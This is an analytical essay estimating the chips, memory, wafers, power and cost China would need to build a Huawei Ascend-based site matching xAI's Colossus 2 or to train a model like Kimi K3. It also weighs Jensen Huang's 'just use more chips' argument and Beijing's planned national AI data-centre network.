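A Chinese-made site as powerful as Colossus 2 would need about 2.2 million Ascend 950DTs, roughly nine times as many as Epoch AI expected Huawei to make with Chinese high-bandwidth memory in 2026. China has enough electricity for such a site and could probably make the logic dies, but it cannot yet make the memory. Training one leading Chinese model would take only about 50,000 chips. Huawei's and Meituan's training runs used thousands or tens of thousands of Ascend chips, almost certainly with foreign memory.

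### How many chips

By June 2026 Colossus 2 had about 440,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips, according to Epoch AI. Together they can perform 2.2 × 10²¹ 8-bit operations per second, or 1,112,000 H100e. A 950DT can perform 10¹⁵ per second, so matching that rate would take 2.2 million of them, or five for every Nvidia chip.

Tesla Mag's *Colossus 2 doublera « d'ici 30 jours »* (2026) reported on 6 December that Epoch AI's directory listed 1,246 MW of IT power for Colossus 2, up from 946 MW. If the extra power feeds more GB300s, the site now has about 1.5 million H100e, and a Chinese-made equivalent would need 2.9 million 950DTs.

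Elon Musk said that the site would roughly double again within about 30 days, and his chip counts support that. Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's SpaceXAI to add another 660,000 AI GPUs this year* reported plans for 1.1 million GB300s and 110,000 GB200s by late December, which would draw about 2.5 GW. Matching that would take about 6 million 950DTs. But the June site is the best basis for calculation, because Epoch AI checked its chip counts against cooling and power equipment.

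The 2.2 million also depends on counting 8-bit arithmetic. Other measures give very different numbers:

| What the Chinese site must match | 950DTs needed |
|---|---|
| Total memory bandwidth | 0.9 million |
| Peak 8-bit speed | 2.2 million |
| Peak 4-bit speed | 2.8 million |
| Delivered speed in large training runs | 3.5 to 4.4 million |

The last row uses Cunningham's estimate that one GB300 does the work of eight to ten Huawei chips in training. A site that mostly ran trained models could use far fewer chips than one built for training.

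### Memory, wafers and optical parts

The table converts 2.2 million 950DTs into parts, using figures from Huawei's current systems and assuming that 80% of packages work.

| Part | Number | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Good HBM stacks | 11 million | 4 per chip |
| Good logic dies | 5.5 million | 2 per chip |
| Kunpeng CPUs | 550,000 to 1.1 million | 1 for every 4 chips in the Atlas 950, 1 for every 2 in CloudMatrix 384 |
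| Optical modules | 11 to 40 million | 5 to 18 per chip |

Memory is the hardest part to supply. The 11 million 24 GB stacks required would hold about a quarter more data than all 13 million smaller stacks that Chinese buyers stockpiled before the US controls. CXMT would have to build far more than 11 million because its yield is low. If a quarter of its stacks work, it would have to build 44 million, compared with about 16 million at SK Hynix's 70% yield.

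Huawei's next chip will not ease the memory problem. The roadmap that Tom's Hardware published in September lists the Ascend 960DT for the first quarter of 2027, with twice the 950DT's 8-bit speed. The site would need only 1.1 million of them, but each has 288 GB of memory, so the site would use 50% more HBM than with the 96 GB version of the 950DT.

The logic dies would take a modest share of SMIC's output. At the 35% yield assumed earlier for a die of this size, 5.5 million good dies need about 109,000 wafers, or 15% of a year's output at the 60,000 wafers a month that Patel and colleagues forecast for 2026. Heffernan's *Sanctions are splitting the AI chip market in two* cites a lower yield of 26% for SMIC's 7 nm process, estimated by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. If that applies to the 950's dies, the site needs about 148,000 wafers, or 21% of the year's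 output. But SMIC's advanced lines are nearly full, so these wafers would displace other customers' chips.

The number of optical modules depends on the network. CloudMatrix 384 uses 18 per chip, 14 in its fast network and apparently four in its slower one, which would mean 40 million for the whole site. Huawei estimates that its UB-Mesh design needs 93% fewer modules, which would cut the 14 to about one. With four more per chip for the slower network, the site would need 11 million. If each link fails once every five years, the site would lose a link about every 29 seconds with 11 million modules, or every eight seconds with 40 million.

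The chips would fill 269 of Huawei's largest systems, the 8,192-chip Atlas 950 SuperPoD. Each takes up 160 cabinets and about 1,000 square metres, according to Liao's newsletter essay *Do Not Underestimate Jensen Huang’s Judgment*, so the site would need about 43,000 cabinets and 27 hectares of floor space. It would also take nearly half of the roughly 600 SuperPoDs that Huawei could make by 2027 under very aggressive assumptions, as calculated in McGuire's Council on Foreign Relations analysis, *China’s AI Chip Deficit*.

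### How long Huawei would need

Epoch AI expected Chinese HBM production in 2026 to be enough for 240,000 950DTs. At that rate, making 2.2 million would take about nine years. At the rate Epoch AI expects for 2028, just under 1 million H100e a year, it would take about 14 months.

A rough completion date also requires a figure for 2027. If output that year is about midway between the two, at 0.5 million H100e, Huawei would have made enough chips by the summer of 2028. With four months for installation, the site would open around the end of that year. Matching Colossus 2 at its larger December 2026 size would delay the opening to early 2029. By then a frontier-scale site will be larger still, as Epoch AI expects Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin to reach 2,263 MW in 2028.

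Including the 950PR would considerably shorten the time needed to make enough chips. Its memory is probably Chinese, though it is not HBM. Huawei planned to make 750,000 950PRs in 2026, which together with the 240,000 950DTs would provide 0.5 million H100e. The site would therefore need a little over two years of production at the 2026 rate. If Huawei kept making 750,000 950PRs a year while its HBM supply grew, it would have enough chips by about September 2027.

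Epoch AI found no sign in Huawei's roadmap that later chips would use phone-type memory. But the September roadmap includes an Ascend 960PR with a bandwidth of 2.4 terabytes per second, a quarter of the 960DT's. This gap suggests that Huawei plans to keep making chips without fast HBM.

The site's total memory bandwidth would equal Colossus 2's. A 950PR reads 1.6 terabytes per second, a fifth of a Blackwell's 8, but the site would have five times as many chips. But each 950PR takes 80 milliseconds to read all 128 GB of its memory, compared with about 35 for a GB300. To answer users as quickly, an operator would have to spread a model across more chips and leave some of each chip's memory unused.

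All these dates assume that every Chinese-made Ascend goes to one site, which no other customer would accept. Horinger, Huawei's flagship campus, has received about 11% of the company's 910Cs. If the new site got the same share of Chinese-made chips, Huawei would have to make about 10 million H100e. Even under Epoch AI's optimistic forecast, production would not reach that total until about 2030.

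Huawei's campus at Wuhu is a better guide to how many chips one site can expect. Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* (2026) projects 201,400 950PRs and 26,000 950DTs there, together about a tenth of the number needed to match Colossus 2. It also lists 83,600 Nvidia H20s at Wuhu, so even one of Huawei's own campuses probably depends partly on foreign accelerators.

### Power

Huawei has not published enough data to settle how much power a 950DT and its share of the surrounding equipment would use. Four ways of estimating it give totals for the site that differ by a factor of more than two:

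| Basis | IT power per chip | IT power for 2.2 million |
|---|---|---|
| Horinger's Building 6: 135 MW for 76,000 950DTs | 1.8 kW | 3.9 GW |
| Wuhu's expansion, mostly 950PRs | 1.3 kW | 2.9 GW |
| CloudMatrix's 2.5-fold efficiency gap | 1.1 kW | 2.4 GW |
| Cunningham's estimate of energy per token | 0.7 kW | 1.5 GW |

The first row uses Epoch AI's projection for a building that is still under construction. The figure in the second row is the extra power Epoch AI expects at Wuhu divided by the number of extra chips.

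The power estimate multiplies Colossus 2's 946 MW by 2.5, because Patel and colleagues found that CloudMatrix 384 uses 2.5 times as much power per operation as Nvidia's GB200 system. But they compared 16-bit speeds, and the 910C has no FP8 circuits. In FP8 the gap would be about fivefold, and the estimate would rise to 4.7 GW.

The fourth estimate is the most favourable to Huawei. Cunningham calculates that a 950DT uses about as much energy per generated token as a GB300 but generates about a third as many tokens per second, so it should draw about a third of the power. The estimate comes from a model of inference, and nobody has published a measurement.

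The table's highest figure, 3.9 GW of IT power, is the safest one for testing whether the grid could cope. Adding 40% for cooling and other overheads brings it to 5.5 GW, which China could supply. Világgazdaság's *Kína elképesztő tempót diktál az AI-versenyben* (2026), a Hungarian summary of Financial Times reporting, puts Inner Mongolia's wind capacity alone at 117 GW and its fossil-fuel capacity at about 130 GW. Wind is intermittent, but the site would use only about 4% of the fossil-fuel capacity.

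The same article says China has about 24 GW of data-centre capacity operating and another 50 GW under construction or announced. Companies have committed to about 15 GW around the city of Ulanqab. If all 15 GW were IT power, it could run more than 8 million 950DTs, nearly four times the number the Colossus 2 equivalent needs. Builders there typically finish a data centre in 12 to 18 months, compared with 18 to 24 in the United States, and some projects can connect directly to their own power stations.

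Heffernan estimates that the Huawei chips made since 2025 can use at most about a tenth of China's data-centre capacity by the end of 2026. If so, more power stations would not help Huawei fill the data centres. Heffernan nevertheless argues that energy will decide the AI contest, and notes that China added more than eight times as much generating capacity as the United States in 2025.

### Training a model the size of Kimi K3

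A site that only has to train a leading model could be much smaller than Colossus 2. Moonshot's Kimi K3, which Western commentators have called frontier-class, has 2.8 trillion parameters but uses only 104 billion for each token. Moonshot has not disclosed how many tokens it trained on, so Cunningham assumed 35 trillion, as for LongCat-2.0, and estimated the pre-training run at 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The usual formula gives 2.2 × 10²⁵, a small difference for this kind of estimate.

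He calculates that 50,000 950DTs would take 49 days to finish the run, with a range of 33 to 146 days, and that the same number of GB300s would take about five days. The table shows the Huawei figure recomputed with the duration formula used for LongCat-2.0. The last row assumes that the 950DT runs half as fast in FP16 as in FP8.

| Format and utilisation | 40% productive time | 63% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
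| FP8, 30% | 46 days | 29 days | 25 days |
| FP8, 20% | 69 days | 44 days | 37 days |
| FP16, 30% | 93 days | 59 days | 49 days |

At 30% utilisation and 75% productive time, 50,000 GB300s would take 4.9 days in FP8, matching Cunningham's figure. On the same assumptions, the 950DTs would take 25 days, about half his estimate of 49. His estimate fits a run in FP16, or one that converts half as large a share of peak speed into useful work as the Nvidia run. He may be right to expect more waste on Huawei's systems, but if developers can use FP8 on a large 950DT cluster and keep it stable, the run should take about a month.

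Chinese factories could supply a cluster of 50,000 950DT chips. That is a fifth of the number of chips with Chinese HBM that Epoch AI expected for 2026. The cluster would need 250,000 good HBM stacks, allowing for packaging losses. At Horinger's 1.8 kilowatts per chip, it would draw about 90 MW, roughly half as much as the buildings now running there.

The experiments before a final run need far more computing power than the run itself. Cunningham estimates that the final run takes at most a fifth of the total. If it takes a fifth, developing a model like K3 would occupy all 50,000 chips for 245 days at his estimated speed. He concludes that 50,000 to 100,000 chips of the 950 class, available for much of a year, could support such a programme. Developers could run some of the smaller experiments on chips from Cambricon and others, but those chips are hard to combine with Ascends in a single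 training run.

However, K3 is a modest target. Its training run is estimated at about a fortieth of the 10²⁷ FLOP reported for GPT-6 Astra. At the speed Cunningham assumes, finishing an Astra-sized run in 90 days would take about 1.1 million 950DTs, half the number needed to match Colossus 2. Under the more generous assumption of 35% utilisation and no interruptions, it would take about 370,000. The requirement is also growing. In November 2025, Epoch AI projected that the largest training run in two years' time could use around 2.5 million H100e, or about 5 million 950DTs.

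K3 shows that a developer can make up for some missing computing power with a model that uses few of its parameters at a time. But if American developers use the same techniques and have 40 times as much computing power, Chinese developers would still be at a disadvantage.

### Can China just use more chips?

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, argued on a podcast in April 2026 that China already has enough computing power for frontier AI. ChinaTalk quotes him as asking, "Why can't they just put 4x, 10x, as many chips together because energy's free?" Nvidia would profit from looser export controls, so Huang has an interest in saying that they do not work, but his argument should still be judged on its merits.

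Cunningham's numbers are reasonable. The Chinese site would need five times as many chips as Colossus 2 by peak 8-bit speed, and eight to ten times as many by his training estimate. Fortune (2026) reports that China has cheaper power than many parts of the United States and can add new data centres more easily.

Electricity would be a small part of the cost. At Ulanqab's price of 0.358 yuan per kilowatt-hour, a 5.5 GW site running at full power would spend about $2.5 billion a year on electricity, compared with about $0.6 billion for a site with Colossus 2's power demand. Epoch AI assumes prices of about $20,000 for a 950DT and $40,000 for a GB300, which would put the chips at $44 billion for the Chinese site and about $18 billion for the American one. The difference in chip costs would equal about 14 years of the difference in electricity costs.

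ChinaTalk replies that large numbers of weak chips cannot easily substitute for stronger ones, for three reasons. Older chips cannot use the low-precision formats developers now train in, have less memory bandwidth, and lose time exchanging data over slower networks.

The first two reasons apply much less to a site built with 950DTs. The chip supports FP8 and FP4, and 2.2 million of them would have 2.5 times Colossus 2's total memory bandwidth. The network problem remains, and it grows with the number of chips.

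Liao answers that ChinaTalk should compare systems rather than chips. Huawei designs the processors, links, switches and software together instead of just connecting many accelerators over an ordinary network. Its CloudMatrix 384 shows that such a system can beat Nvidia's rack in total 16-bit speed and memory, though it uses more power. Liao adds that a system half as efficient as Nvidia's is still worth buying if Nvidia's is unavailable, and that customers with no alternative will help Huawei improve it.

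This is a good answer to the claim that weak chips cannot work together, and Meituan's training run supports it. But Liao concedes that nobody has yet shown that Huawei's largest systems are stable and efficient over long runs, and better organisation helps only with chips that Huawei has already made. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce a quarter as many chips as Nvidia in 2026, while Huang's argument depends on China having several times more. McGuire calculates that even a hundredfold increase in Huawei's output by 2027 would leave it with less than half of Nvidia's total computing power.

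China could still concentrate its limited supply in one place. Colossus 2 has about 5% of the computing power that Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce in 2026, but Huawei would need more than two years at its 2026 production rate to supply a Chinese-made equivalent, even counting the 950PR. Huang is therefore right that China could power such a site and probably make it work, but wrong to treat the chips as the easy part.

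### Beijing's plan and its rule on foreign chips

The Chinese government may soon try to build at this scale. Tom's Hardware's *China drafts $295 billion plan to build national AI data center grid* reports, citing Bloomberg, that officials are drafting a plan to spend about 2 trillion yuan over five years on a national network of AI data centres. Domestic suppliers such as Huawei would provide at least 80% of the technology. China Mobile and China Telecom would run most of the sites and connect them by 2028.

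At Epoch AI's general estimate of $38 billion per gigawatt, a 3.9 GW site would cost about $149 billion, so the plan's budget could pay for two Colossus 2 equivalents, or about 2.2 million H100e. The estimate reflects Nvidia's hardware prices, so cheaper Huawei chips might allow a third.

The supply of chips is a tighter limit. If 80% of those 2.2 million H100e had to come from Chinese-made chips with HBM, the plan would need about 1.8 million H100e of them. On the forecasts above, Huawei would make about 1.6 million H100e from 2026 to 2028, for all its customers. Adding 750,000 950PRs a year, or successors of the same speed, would raise the total to about 2.7 million, and the plan would take two-thirds of it. Cambricon and other Chinese designers could add some chips, but they would need memory and wafers from the same factories as Huawei. An 80% share by 2028 is therefore plausible only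 if "domestic" means Chinese-designed, or if operators fill many of the sites later.

The way officials count the 80% also matters. If a site had 80 Ascend 950s for every 20 GB300s, four-fifths of its accelerators would be domestic, but the Nvidia chips would provide about 55% of its computing power.

An existing rule may prohibit that mixture. According to the same article, by November 2025 Beijing had barred foreign accelerators from data centres that receive state funds, and had reportedly told projects less than 30% complete to remove Nvidia, AMD and Intel parts. The rule would presumably apply to the new network, which would rely heavily on government bonds. The 20% of foreign technology would then have to be in equipment other than accelerators.

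As reported, the rule covers whose accelerators a site uses, not where their parts come from. A data centre full of Ascend 910Cs would comply even though the chips contain Korean memory and often Taiwanese logic dies. Officials could close this gap by requiring a minimum share of Chinese-made memory, but Huawei could not yet meet a high minimum without leaving many of the planned buildings empty.
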